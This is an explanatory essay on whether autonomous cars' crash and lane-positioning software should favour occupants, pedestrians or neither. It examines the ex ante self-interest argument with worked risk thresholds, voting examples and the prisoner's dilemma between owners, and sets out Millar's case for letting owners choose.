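# Should autonomous cars prioritise occupants or pedestrians? The self-interest argument and its limits

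## The choice between people inside and outside the car

An automated car is a car whose software does all the driving, at least in some places or conditions. It can hurt its occupants, whether they are owners, relatives or paying riders, and people outside, chiefly pedestrians and cyclists. Most safety improvements, such as better sensors, help both groups. But in some traffic situations, the car can lower the risk to one group only by raising it for the other. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have disagreed since the mid-2010s about how the software should divide the risk in these conflicts, and about who should get to choose.

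A human driver in that position has perhaps a second and acts on reflex, and the law makes some allowance for this. An automated car's software also acts within moments, but people decided beforehand how it would act. Davnall (2019) points out in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that they did so in a lab or a design meeting, before the first production car left the factory. They had time to think, so they cannot use haste as an excuse, and their choice is built into every car of that design.

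Designers of autonomous cars cannot avoid choosing between people inside and outside the car. Software that ranks possible paths by any measure, even smoothness of ride, will still send the car one way or another when protecting one group endangers the other. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) adds that the programming needs a rule for such situations even if they never arise.

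### Three cases and three rules

Bonnefon and colleagues described three situations that have become the standard cases. In each, a collision is unavoidable, and the car can either stay on course or swerve.

- Several pedestrians are in the car's path, and a swerve would kill one passer-by instead.
- One pedestrian is in the car's path, and a swerve would kill the car's own occupant.
- Several pedestrians are in the car's path, and again a swerve would kill the occupant.

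The cases are based on the trolley problem, the philosopher Philippa Foot's thought experiment about a runaway tram that will kill five people unless the driver steers it towards one. In the passer-by case, which is closest to Foot's original, the occupant is safe whatever happens. The case therefore tests whether the number of people killed should matter and whether steering into somebody is worse than failing to avoid somebody else. Only the cases where an occupant could die involve a choice between people inside and outside the car.

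Three kinds of rule are on offer for them. Suppose the software works out, for each path, the expected number of deaths inside the car and outside it, and picks the path with the smallest value of

*k* × (expected deaths inside) + (expected deaths outside).

The dispute is over the value of the weight *k*. When *k* is 1, the rule is neutral. It counts everyone's risk equally and so minimises expected deaths. Survey researchers call a car that follows this neutral rule "utilitarian". When *k* is above 1, the rule favours occupants, and when *k* is below 1, it favours pedestrians and cyclists. As an example, a car might kill all the pedestrians in its path if it stays on course, or everyone inside if it swerves. The example uses a weight of 3 for the rule that favours occupants and 1/3 for the rule that favours pedestrians.

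| Occupants | Pedestrians in the path | Occupant-favouring (*k* = 3) | Neutral (*k* = 1) | Pedestrian-favouring (*k* = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | swerve | swerve | swerve |
| 1 | 2 | stay | swerve | swerve |
| 1 | 1 | stay | tie | swerve |
| 2 | 1 | stay | stay | swerve |
| 4 | 1 | stay | stay | stay |

The rules agree when one group far outnumbers the other and disagree when the numbers are closer. An occupant-favouring rule with a weight of 3 is still moderate. Surveys often describe a car that always protects its occupants, which means letting *k* grow without limit. Such a car would stay on course in every row.

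Assuming certain death on both sides is also a simplification. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a car may avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, given that the occupant is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the rider is to survive being hit by the car. Suppose the occupant's chance of dying is 1 in 10 and the rider's is 6 in 10. The neutral rule then favours swerving, even with one person on each side, and so does the rule with *k* = 3. A car body protects only the people inside it, so counting risks equally will often mean that occupants bear a small risk to spare someone outside the car from a large one.

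### "Slam on the brakes"

Many engineers and some philosophers think the choice between occupants and pedestrians matters little in practice, because such emergencies will almost never happen. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, calls this the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and reports a version from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Himmelreich argues that a car going slowly enough to choose its path can usually avoid the dilemma, while a car going too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose.

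Davnall goes further and argues that even if the emergency does happen, the car should brake in a straight line, whoever is in front of it. Braking and steering both use the tyres' limited grip, and a tyre pushed past that limit slides and grips less. A car that swerves while braking hard must therefore either brake less, and hit whatever it hits at a higher speed, or skid. In one study that Davnall quotes, a pedestrian's risk of death at an impact speed of 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A skidding car may spin and take the impact on its side, where it protects its occupants poorly. For an impact at 30 mph, Davnall cites a driver fatality risk of 3% from the front and 25% from the side.

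To justify a swerve despite this, the software would have to determine that the people on the other path were fewer or less at risk, and Davnall doubts that it could. Sensors at car height cannot count people hidden behind others. Schoolchildren in the road may also jump back onto the pavement, into the path of the swerve.

This is a good argument against treating the standard cases as a description of what cars will meet. Its main limit, which Davnall states, is that it covers only emergencies in which no other vehicle is involved. If a heavy truck is coming head-on, braking does little to protect anyone. And when the obstacle is a pedestrian, the pedestrian bears most of the risk that remains after braking. So a policy of always braking in a straight line also divides risk between people, and when pedestrians are ahead, it leaves the occupants fairly safe. It may still be the right policy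 if the alternative is an uncontrolled skid.

Bonnefon and colleagues respond to the objection that such cases are rare by pointing out that, with millions of automated cars on the road, even improbable events will occur. This does not answer Davnall, because if braking is the best response, it remains so however often the events occur. Keeling argues instead that the cases can be useful even if they never occur. Physicists use the ideal gas law to understand how real gases behave, although no real gas is ideal. Similarly, an idealised collision can help show which features of an outcome the software ought to weigh, and somebody has to decide that before "expected harm" means anything. This seems right as a defence of the philosophical method, but it does not show that the choice between occupants and people outside will make much difference on real roads.

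### Small risks, many times over

The better reply is about ordinary driving rather than emergencies. It comes from the psychologist Azim Shariff, who co-authored the 2016 paper and the Moral Machine, an online survey that put variants of the standard cases to volunteers nearly 40 million times. In Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), he described a car driving down a lane with a truck on its right and a bicycle lane on its left. If its software always keeps it slightly nearer the bicycle lane, the car becomes a little less likely to hit other vehicles and a little more likely to hit a cyclist. Nobody would see an ethical problem on any one trip. Over millions or billions of such situations, Shariff said, "either more cyclists will die, or more passengers will die". Shariff and colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem.

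Shariff gave no figures, so those below are illustrative. If a million automated cars each passed a cyclist in this way about three times a day, they would make roughly a billion passes a year. Suppose the yearly deaths depend on the car's position in its lane as follows.

| Position in the lane | Cyclists who die | Occupants who die | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm towards the cyclist | 14 | 2 | 16 |
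| Middle | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 cm towards the truck | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 40 cm towards the truck | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The neutral rule puts the car 20 cm towards the truck, where total deaths are lowest. If each occupant's death has a weight of 3, the best position is 20 cm towards the cyclist. With a weight of 1/3, it is 40 cm towards the truck. None of these positions involves a swerve. Moving from 20 cm towards the cyclist to the neutral position raises an occupant's risk of death on a single pass by four in a billion. Over the year, that move leads to four more occupant deaths and eight fewer cyclist deaths. Emergency braking does not remove the choice, because the car takes up its position before any emergency.

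Engineers have also worked on how wide a gap to leave. In *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, a patent held by Google, Dolgov and Urmson (2015) describe software that classifies a vehicle alongside as a motorcycle, a car or a truck. The software keeps a wider gap from a motorcycle or a truck than from a car, and it also keeps a wide gap from cyclists and pedestrians. The extra room presumably benefits mainly the car's own occupants when the neighbour is a truck, and mainly the rider when it is a motorcycle. Each gap is marked by a virtual line that the car should not cross. One claim in the patent covers the case where the lines on either side are closer together than the car is wide. The car must then cross one of them, and the software chooses which by comparing the types of the two neighbours. The claim doesn't specify which type should get the room. The patent doesn't prove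 that any car drives this way, but it does show that fitting between two neighbours is a practical design problem.

The added risk to a car's occupants need not equal the reduction in risk to people outside it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated a car that gave equal weight to its own risk and that of other road users, and compared it with a car that considered only its own risk. The first car's own risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher, and the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. These percentages are changes in computed risk scores, not in deaths.

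Speed and following distance raise the same issue, but slowing down for a cyclist, or waiting behind one, usually makes both parties safer and only delays the car's occupants. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that assigns every road user a risk for each path the car might take, and gives an example in which the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking is too risky. Strictly speaking, this is not a conflict between one person's safety and another's, because the occupants lose only time. Waiting would probably resolve many apparent conflicts, but not all of them, because a car that accepted no risk would never move, and whenever it does overtake, it has to choose how much room to leave.

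### The argument from self-interest

The worked example treats cyclists and occupants as separate populations, but many people both cycle and travel by car. Someone equally likely to be on the bicycle or in the car would want the position with 12 total deaths, even if they cared nothing for strangers, because it gives them the best chance of surviving.

The self-interest argument starts from the fact that citizens walk and cycle as well as ride in cars. When they judge a rule in advance (ex ante), they do not know whether they will be inside or outside the car in a conflict. According to the argument, a rule that favours occupants adds more to citizens' danger outside the car than it removes inside, so for their own sake they should want cars that do not favour occupants.

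Critics name three reasons why cars might favour their occupants over people outside. One is that the public may think a car should protect its occupants first. Another is that voters and their representatives could reject a neutral rule or write protection of occupants into law. The third is that owners choose a car expecting to ride in it, and they benefit on every trip if it favours them.

Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed people recruited online in the United States. Respondents mostly approved of neutral cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in protective ones themselves and disliked the idea of a law enforcing neutrality. The researchers concluded that few people would choose to ride in neutral cars if both kinds were on sale. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to program cars to favour their occupants.

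## The self-interest argument step by step

The self-interest argument fits into a sentence, but its conclusion follows only from several premises that people seldom spell out.

1. Every citizen is inside a car in some conflicts and on foot or on a bicycle in others.
2. Citizens choose the rule ex ante.
3. Compared with an occupant-favouring rule, a neutral rule removes more risk from the person outside than it adds for the occupant.
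4. Each citizen wants the rule that gives them the lowest overall risk of death.
5. No citizen is inside the car in so large a share of conflicts that the added risk there outweighs the reduction outside.

Therefore, every citizen should prefer a neutral rule to an occupant-favouring one.

The last premise usually goes unsaid, and it is the most doubtful of the five. Without it, the other four support only the weaker conclusion that a neutral rule makes the population as a whole safer.

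A neutral rule could benefit each person, people on average, or a majority, and these claims are easy to confuse. If each person gains, the other two claims follow. But people can gain on average while most lose a little and a few gain a lot. A majority can also gain while total harm rises. Which claim matters depends on the argument's purpose. A philosopher looking for a rule that nobody has a selfish reason to reject needs every person to gain. A transport ministry that wants fewer deaths needs only an average gain, and a campaign to win a referendum on selfish votes needs a majority to gain.

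### Deciding before anyone knows the victims

The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin gave an early version of the argument in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2015). They discuss software that weighs potential victims against each other when an accident is unavoidable, to keep the number and severity of injuries as low as possible. An obvious objection comes from Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. A passer-by whom the car kills to save five others seems to be a clear case of this.

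They answer by judging the rule at the time people adopt it, before there are any victims. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, a legal article on crash software, summarises the reasoning in two steps. First, a moral norm must serve the interests of everyone concerned ex ante. Second, a rule that reduces deaths does this because it lowers each person's risk of dying in traffic. According to Schäffner (2024), in *Unfallalgorithmen*, a book on the ethics of crash software, this is supposed to meet Kant's objection because a rule that benefits everybody also treats everybody as an end, and not only as a means.

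Not knowing the victims' names would not be enough by itself to justify a rule that minimises deaths. Schäffner quotes the legal scholar Eric Hilgendorf, who points out that sending out a drone to kill the next person it meets is just as wrong as aiming it at a known victim. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's reasoning therefore depends on the claim that the rule improves everyone's prospects, whereas the drone worsens them.

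An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry made a similar argument in 2017. It held that programming a car to minimise victims could be compatible with the constitution's guarantee of human dignity if the programming reduced every road user's risk equally. It reasoned that, before anyone could identify the victims, such programming was in the interest even of the people it later sacrificed. According to von Ungern-Sternberg, the commission's members disagreed on this question and settled on the cautious wording as a compromise.

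The claim that each person gains is fairly plausible when the choice is between a larger and a smaller group of pedestrians. As von Ungern-Sternberg says, chance decides which group somebody is in, so few people could predict that they will usually be in the smaller one. But someone who has driven to work for twenty years can predict quite well that they will usually be inside the car. The argument therefore needs an extra step before it applies to choices between occupants and pedestrians. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin themselves list the danger of raising the risk for particular groups among the main issues their article addresses.

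Nida-Rümelin has since become much more hostile to such calculations. In *Ethical Non-comparability*, a chapter of their book on digital humanism, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) reject any software that weighs one human life against another, however many lives it would save. Their objection rests on individual rights, so it would hold even if everyone did gain ex ante.

### Equal chances

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) start from self-interest more openly. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, reconstruct their argument to criticise it. Gogoll and Müller first argue that one rule should bind all cars, because separate selfish choices would lead to a prisoner's dilemma. They then ask which rule a selfish person would want. Since nobody can know what position they will occupy in a future accident, Gogoll and Müller say each person should assume an equal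 chance of occupying each one. On that assumption, the rule that minimises total harm also gives each person the best chance of escaping death and injury.

The economist John Harsanyi had used the same reasoning in the 1950s about how a society should distribute its goods. Suppose a community has *N* positions and position *i* brings its holder a utility of *U<sub>i</sub>*. Someone with a 1/*N* chance of landing in each position has an expected utility of

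(*U*<sub>1</sub> + *U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *U<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*,

which is also the average utility of the community. A person who picks the best gamble for themselves therefore picks the distribution with the highest average. Nothing in the calculation requires them to care about anyone else.

If everyone faces the same chances, it is equivalent to say that each person gains, that the average person gains or that a majority gains. This makes the argument look stronger than it is. Hübner and White note that Harsanyi introduces ignorance as a moral constraint, meant to make the choice just, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about people. As a moral constraint, it is a form of the veil of ignorance, in which people choose a rule as if they did not know which position they will occupy. The objection that commuters know roughly where they will be then fails, because they are meant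 to ignore that knowledge. But an argument that requires people to ignore what they know about their own lives is an argument from fairness, which a purely selfish person has no reason to accept.

The assumption of equal chances is plainly false for many people. Schäffner objects that traffic risks depend on how people travel, how often they travel and how carefully they behave. Pedestrians are generally in more danger than people in cars, and someone who walks a lot is exposed to more of that danger than someone who mostly drives. The argument can survive this objection, but only if it replaces equal chances with each person's own.

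Gogoll and Müller's conclusion also has a gap. They say that cars should minimise harm for "all people affected", but they add in a footnote that somebody still has to decide whether this includes pedestrians or only people in motor vehicles. If it covered only people in vehicles, their rule would not settle how to divide risk between occupants and pedestrians. Hübner and White reply that the premises give no principled reason to exclude pedestrians, because a person who does not know their future position might turn out to be one. That seems right, so the self-interest argument has to count people outside the car.

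### One person's threshold

The calculation can use the small risks of ordinary driving, which Krügel and Uhl (2022) also treat as an ethical matter. In each conflict between one occupant and one person outside the car, switching from an occupant-favouring rule to the neutral rule adds a risk *A* for the occupant and removes a risk *B* from the person outside. One unit of risk might be a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

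Each person has an occupant share *q*, the fraction of their conflicts in which they are inside the car. In the remaining fraction, 1 − *q*, they are outside. If a person goes through *n* conflicts a year, the switch changes their yearly risk by

*n* × [*qA* − (1 − *q*)*B*].

They gain if this is negative, so the added risk *qA* must be smaller than the reduction (1 − *q*)*B*. Rearranging gives the condition

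*q* < *B* / (*A* + *B*).

When *A* is 1 and *B* is 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. Someone who is inside the car in 75% of their conflicts gains from the neutral rule, while someone who is inside in 85% loses.

| Risk removed outside (*B*) for each unit added inside (*A* = 1) | A person gains if their occupant share is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

The number of conflicts, *n*, affects how much somebody gains or loses but not whether they gain. The occupant share differs from the share of travel by car. An hour on a motorway may involve no conflict with a pedestrian, while a ten-minute walk through a town centre may involve several. Someone who covers 95% of their distance by car could therefore have an occupant share well below 95%.

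The premise that *B* is larger than *A* needs evidence only to establish how much larger it is. The neutral rule picks the option with the lowest total risk, so replacing the old rule's option with a different one cannot raise the total. As long as the software estimates the risks correctly, *B* is therefore at least as large as *A*.

The threshold also has a ceiling, which depends on the rule that the neutral one replaces. Suppose the old rule gave each occupant's death a weight of *k*. It would spare the occupant a risk of *A* by imposing a risk of *B* on the person outside only if *k* × *A* was at least as large as *B*. So *B* always lies between *A* and *kA*, and the threshold can never be higher than *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 75% for a weight of 3.

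In the lane-position example, moving from a weight of 3 to the neutral rule spared two cyclists for each extra occupant who died, so *B* is twice *A* and the threshold is 67%. A frequent driver with an occupant share of 70% would be worse off under the neutral rule. If the car had protected its occupants however many other people it endangered, *B* could have been ten or a hundred times *A*, and almost anyone who ever walked would gain from the change. Self-interest is therefore a strong argument against a car that always puts its occupants first, but a much weaker one against a car that favours them slightly.

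Taken literally, the claim that each person gains is probably false in any large country. One person who never goes near traffic except in a car is enough to refute it, because their occupant share is 100% and they lose at any value of *B*. Supporters would do better to claim that nearly everyone gains, which is true only if nearly everyone is below the threshold.

### Why the average person gains

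In one-to-one conflicts, the neutral rule does not put the average person at a disadvantage, even in a country where people drive almost everywhere. Each conflict involves one person inside the car and one outside, so the two positions are equally common however the people in them usually travel.

The switch adds *A* in each of the hundred occupant places and removes *B* in each of the hundred outside places. Total risk changes by 100 × (*A* − *B*), so it falls whenever *B* exceeds *A*. The average person's risk, which is the total divided by the number of people, then falls too. More driving cannot reverse this result. A country where nobody walked or cycled would have no such conflicts, and in a country where few people do, those few fill most of the outside places.

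So the average occupant share is always one half if each person is weighted by the number of conflicts they go through. Travel surveys cannot disprove this, because they count journeys or kilometres, not how often people are in conflicts as occupants or pedestrians.

This average covers everyone involved in a conflict, including children and foreign visitors, who walk and cycle but mostly cannot vote. The average voter could therefore lose even though the average person gains. Something similar can happen if a town makes its own rule. When residents of a suburb drive through a neighbouring city every day, they make up many of the car occupants in conflicts there, while the city's residents are the people outside the cars. A neutral rule would lower the total risk across both towns, but the suburb's residents might be worse off on average.

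### How a majority can lose

The reduction can also be very uneven within a single electorate. Suppose there are 100 conflicts among 100 people, 80 of whom are drivers. Drivers are the occupants in 96 of the conflicts and, because they sometimes walk, the people outside the car in 40. Non-drivers are the occupants in the other 4, as passengers, and the people outside in the other 60.

Suppose first that *A* is 1 and *B* is 2. The neutral rule adds 96 units of risk to the drivers when they are in cars and removes 80 when they are on foot, leaving them 16 units worse off in total, or 0.2 each. The non-drivers take on 4 units and lose 120, leaving them 116 units better off, or 5.8 each. Total risk falls by 100 units, yet the drivers, who are four fifths of the population, would vote against the rule if they cared only about their own risk.

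| | 80 drivers | 20 non-drivers | All 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant places | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Outside places | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Occupant share | 71% | 6% | 50% |
| Change in risk per person if *B* = 2 | +0.2 | −5.8 | −1 |
| Change in risk per person if *B* = 4 | −0.8 | −11.8 | −3 |

If *B* is 4 instead, the drivers still take on 96 units but shed 160, so each of them gains 0.8. Everyone is now better off, so the vote should be unanimous. The drivers' habits haven't changed, but the threshold has risen from 67%, just below their occupant share of 71%, to 80%. The drivers break even when *B* is 2.4.

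Even unanimity would not meet the German commission's condition, read literally. The commission asked for the risk to fall to the same degree for every road user, but here each non-driver gains almost fifteen times as much as each driver. Requiring everyone to gain is already strict, and requiring everyone to gain equally would rule out almost any change to traffic.

The example also shows why it is risky to infer from a fall in deaths that a majority has a selfish reason to vote in favour. When *B* is 2, the drivers' loss is small, and they might well accept it for the sake of the non-drivers. But they would then be voting out of generosity or fairness, so their votes would not support the self-interest argument.

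### Children, crowded cars and careless pedestrians

The calculation so far assumes that each person cares only about their own life, which is true of few people. Schäffner mentions that arguments from survival leave out altruistic interests. The simplest way to include them is to add up the conflicts of everyone whose safety a person cares about. Suppose a parent has an occupant share of 80% and their child, who walks to school, has a share of 40%. If both go through the same number of conflicts and the parent cares equally about both lives, the share that matters to the parent is 60%. With *B* at twice *A*, the parent would lose individually from the neutral rule but favours it for the family.

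Concern for children and friends can also count against the neutral rule, because they ride in the car too. In Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, respondents were especially reluctant to buy a neutral car when they thought of family members riding in it. People asked about buying a car naturally think of their child in the back seat. That child's safety is just as much at stake when they cycle past somebody else's car, where the buyer's own car can't protect them. Care for one's family therefore supports the neutral rule only to the extent that people consider all the ways traffic puts their families at risk.

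If the only possible outcomes are surviving the year and dying, risk aversion doesn't affect which rule people choose, because a cautious person and a gambler both want the lowest chance of dying. People may choose differently if they care about more than that chance. Some may dread being killed by their own car more than being killed by a stranger's. Others may want a guarantee that no car will ever steer towards them in certain places, such as on a pavement or in a roadside café. Hübner and White think many people would want this kind of protection. Minimising expected deaths doesn't provide it, and a person could reasonably accept a slightly higher overall risk to have it.

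Cars often carry more than one person, so there are more occupant places than the one-to-one model assumes. With an average of 1.5 people in the car and one person outside, occupants would fill 60% of the places. The average person still gains, because a neutral rule counts every occupant and exposes them to more risk only if total risk falls. But when it does, a larger majority may now lose. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) puts average occupancy well below 1.5, which implies that most cars carry only the driver. According to the same article, a full car would rarely have reason to sacrifice its passengers, since a car carrying four people would do so only if at least four pedestrians were in danger. The one-to-one model is therefore a fair approximation for private cars at present, though shared taxis and minibuses could change that.

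Most seriously, the argument overlooks that people may behave differently once they know the rule. Pedestrians who trust cars to protect them may step into the road more carelessly. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe six people who walk into the street without paying attention to traffic, so that the car can spare them only by seriously injuring its occupant or a pedestrian on the pavement. They object mainly that sparing the six would be unfair to people who have done nothing wrong. If carelessness made such conflicts more common, it would also undermine the self-interest calculation.

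A small increase in conflicts can cancel the benefit of a neutral rule. Suppose that under the occupant-favouring rule, each conflict carries 1 unit of risk for the occupant and 10 for the person outside. The neutral rule changes these to 2 and 8, so the total falls from 11 to 10. If pedestrians respond by causing 10% more conflicts, the total returns to 11, and any further increase makes the neutral rule worse. If the risks under the neutral rule were 2 and 6, conflicts would have to rise by 37.5% to cancel the benefit. These figures are invented, but they show that the average person's gain is secure only if the number of conflicts stays roughly constant.

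Changes in behaviour could also help the argument. If streets became safer for people outside cars, more people might walk or cycle. Their occupant shares would fall, so fewer people would lose from a neutral rule. More people outside would probably also mean more conflicts with cars, so the effect on total deaths is hard to predict. That effect might take years to become clear, and a voter judging by their present habits would not count this change in behaviour.

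### Neutral, or in favour of pedestrians?

The conclusion that cars should not favour their occupants is compatible with both a neutral rule and one that favours pedestrians. Bracanović (2024), who criticises such proposals, says it is widely believed that mandatory settings should divide deaths impartially between passengers and pedestrians and save the side with more lives. Self-interest supports that position for the average person, but hardly anyone's own interest matches it exactly.

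Someone with an occupant share of *q* wants the smallest possible value of

*q* × (risk inside) + (1 − *q*) × (risk outside).

Dividing by 1 − *q* puts this in the same form as the general rule for weighing deaths, with a weight on occupants of

*k* = *q* / (1 − *q*).

The weight that best serves a person's self-interest therefore depends on how often they are in the car. If they are in the car in half of their conflicts, the best weight is 1, the neutral rule. If they are in the car in a quarter of them, it is 1/3, which favours pedestrians, and if they are in the car in three quarters, it is 3, which favours occupants.

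For the eighty drivers in the voting example, the ideal weight is 96/40, or 2.4. They would prefer the neutral rule to a car that protects its occupants whatever the risk to others, but they would most like a rule that moderately favours occupants. In the lane-position example, a weight of 2.4 puts the car in the middle of its lane. The drivers have enough votes to get this position, which causes one more death a year than the neutral position. More generally, if people voted only on their own risk, the weight that suits the voter with the median occupant share could beat any other in a straight vote.

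In the same way, a selfish majority could support a rule that favours pedestrians. In a reversed example, which might describe a dense city centre, twenty heavy drivers fill 60 occupant places and 4 outside places, while eighty people who mostly walk and cycle fill 40 and 96. The eighty now have an occupant share of 29% and an ideal weight of about 0.4. They would vote for cars that favour people outside, and total deaths would be higher than under the neutral rule, because a departure from neutrality in either direction raises deaths or leaves them unchanged. Self-interest gives no reason to think that this majority is right and the drivers' majority wrong.

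Anyone who wants a pedestrian-favouring rule for a whole country needs a different premise. One candidate is to judge a rule by the risk to whoever is worst off. Suppose a car can leave its occupant with a risk of 1 and a pedestrian with a risk of 10, or change these to 5 and 8. Under the neutral rule, the car takes the first option, because the total risk is 11 rather than 13. Under the worst-off premise, it takes the second, because the greatest risk to anyone falls from 10 to 8. This premise will often favour people outside the car, since they have no vehicle protecting them. But somebody who knows that they are usually in the car has no selfish reason to accept it.

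The other candidate is responsibility. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that people who voluntarily create a danger should bear more of it than those who happen to be in its way. On this view, designers should by default program a car to put the higher chance of harm on its user rather than on an innocent person outside. If Kauppinen is right, this holds even for a user who drives everywhere and would never benefit from the rule as a pedestrian.

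## Owner's choice or one rule for all cars

A rule can suit nearly everyone when all cars follow it and still be a bad choice for each owner acting alone. Suppose someone with an occupant share of 60% is in ten conflicts a year, six as an occupant and four as a pedestrian, and the neutral rule adds 1 unit of risk inside the car and removes 4 outside. If every car adopts the rule, this person's yearly risk rises by 6 units while riding and falls by 16 while walking. But the car that endangers them on foot is always somebody else's, so if they switched only their own car back to favouring its occupants, they would avoid the extra 6 units and keep the 16-unit reduction.

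Gogoll and Müller distinguish a personal ethics setting, which each owner or rider chooses, from a mandatory ethics setting, which the state imposes on every car. They argue that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma: each person would choose what is safest for them, and everyone would end up in more danger than if they had all chosen differently. A mandatory setting that minimises harm would therefore be in everyone's considered interest, even though it might one day sacrifice them.

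### The tunnel and the two drivers

Gogoll and Müller base their argument on a tunnel case. The philosopher Jason Millar describes the best-known one in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). An automated car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can either kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its occupant.

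The car's software needs a default response to such a case. Gogoll and Müller object to letting each owner choose it. This seems tolerant, since people disagree about what the response should be, but their objection is to what happens when all owners choose for themselves. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a slide presentation of their article, reproduces an example in which one car carries two people, another carries one, and only one car's occupants can survive. If a harm-minimising setting is mandatory, the person travelling alone dies. If both cars put their own occupants first, either car's occupants may die, and with even chances the expected number of deaths is 1.5. Each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats, so their chance of dying is one in three under the mandatory setting and one in two under selfish ones.

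To explain why someone would choose the selfish setting, Gogoll and Müller imagine a driver called Johanna, who believes that everybody else's car minimises harm. She still does better if her own car puts her life first. A two-driver version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that every year Johanna's car has one conflict in which it could harm another driver, Karl, and Karl's car has one in which it could harm her. In each conflict, a neutral car leaves 2 units of risk for its occupant and 2 for the other person, while an occupant-favouring car leaves 1 for its occupant and 6 for the other person. The table adds up each driver's risk from the two conflicts.

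| | Karl's car is neutral | Karl's car favours Karl |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna's car is neutral** | Johanna 4, Karl 4 | Johanna 8, Karl 3 |
| **Johanna's car favours Johanna** | Johanna 3, Karl 8 | Johanna 7, Karl 7 |

Whatever Karl does, Johanna cuts her own risk by 1 if her car favours her. The same is true for Karl, so they both choose cars that favour them and each face a risk of 7, when each could have faced a risk of 4.

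Two people who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes escape such a trap by responding in kind. But drivers mostly meet strangers, only once, and cannot see how those strangers have set their cars. Manufacturers could agree on a common standard, but Gogoll and Müller think this would be hard to arrange in a global industry, especially if customers wanted something else. They conclude that the state should write the harm-minimising rule into an industry standard that binds manufacturers directly.

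Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a further step in their argument, which is that even people who start with a self-sacrificing setting would notice selfish drivers taking advantage of them and switch. The payoff table doesn't establish this prediction about motives. In the table, each neutral car lowers total risk by 3 units whatever the other car does, so a generous owner's sacrifice is not wasted. How many owners would switch is an empirical question, though the surveys in which people approve of neutral cars but want protective ones for themselves suggest that many would.

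The three-seat example also depends on people moving between seats. If someone who always drives alone meets a car with two people in it, the lone driver is certain to die under the mandatory setting but has an even chance of surviving under selfish settings. In a footnote, Gogoll and Müller ask whether people would share cars to make themselves less of a target. They say it would depend partly on how much people value time alone, and they think it very unlikely that many would pay for company. The problem is small when most cars carry only the driver, because the two cars then usually hold the same number of people.

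### When the other person is on foot

The payoff table also applies if Karl is crossing the road when Johanna's car endangers him, and she is crossing it when his car endangers her. But each of them must sometimes be the one in the car, because someone who is always a pedestrian has no setting to choose and so can't offer restraint in return for a driver's.

Suppose instead that Johanna drives everywhere and Karl walks everywhere. Only one car is involved, and only she controls it.

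| | Johanna's risk | Karl's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna's car is neutral | 2 | 2 |
| Johanna's car favours Johanna | 1 | 6 |

Johanna wants the second row and Karl wants the first. This is an ordinary conflict of interest in which one person has control. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides regret the outcome of mutual selfishness, because Johanna has nothing to regret. A person who never walks or cycles near traffic therefore has no selfish reason to cooperate with those who do.

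Most people are somewhere in between, and whether they gain from a neutral rule for all cars depends on which side of the threshold their occupant share falls. The threshold doesn't affect the setting they would choose for their own car, because they are safer while riding in it if it favours occupants.

Committed drivers do have a selfish interest in how cars treat one another. In the first table, a rule that made both cars neutral left Johanna 3 units a year better off. If the same rule left her 1 unit worse off in conflicts with pedestrians, she would still gain 2 overall, and might vote for it. But she would keep all 3 under a rule that made cars neutral towards each other and let them favour their occupants over pedestrians. Self-interest therefore gives drivers a reason to agree on neutrality between cars, but not towards pedestrians. Gogoll and Müller's own example would fit such an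 agreement, since all three people in it are inside cars.

Communication between cars could make the pact easier to carry out. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) treats two cars that decide together as facing one joint dilemma, and applies a policy of saving "the one in the car", which it describes as a potential policy for future Mercedes-Benz vehicles. In its example, the two cars can take separate lanes and kill all the pedestrians, collide head-on and kill their own passengers, or send one car into a bus. If the policy governs joint decisions, the cars must take separate lanes. The paper concludes that the policy was probably meant for each vehicle individually, but the example shows that cars can cooperate to save their passengers by sacrificing pedestrians.

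### Millar's case for letting owners choose

Millar thinks designers have no authority to decide the tunnel case. He argues that it is in effect an end-of-life decision for the person in the car, and it is settled in medicine that patients make those decisions themselves. Patients decide whether to have chemotherapy, and dying patients decide whether they want resuscitation if their heart stops. A doctor who overrides them acts paternalistically. A company that fixes the answer in software does the same to its customers, which Millar calls "paternalism by design".

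On this view, the tunnel case has no right answer that a designer could apply to everyone. A very old driver might always choose to die so that a child can live. Somebody devoted to animals might choose to hit the wall even to spare a deer, and most people might choose not to swerve. Millar does not want cars to ask their owners about everything. Doctors seek consent only for sufficiently serious matters, and designers would likewise have to work out which choices are serious enough to put to the owner.

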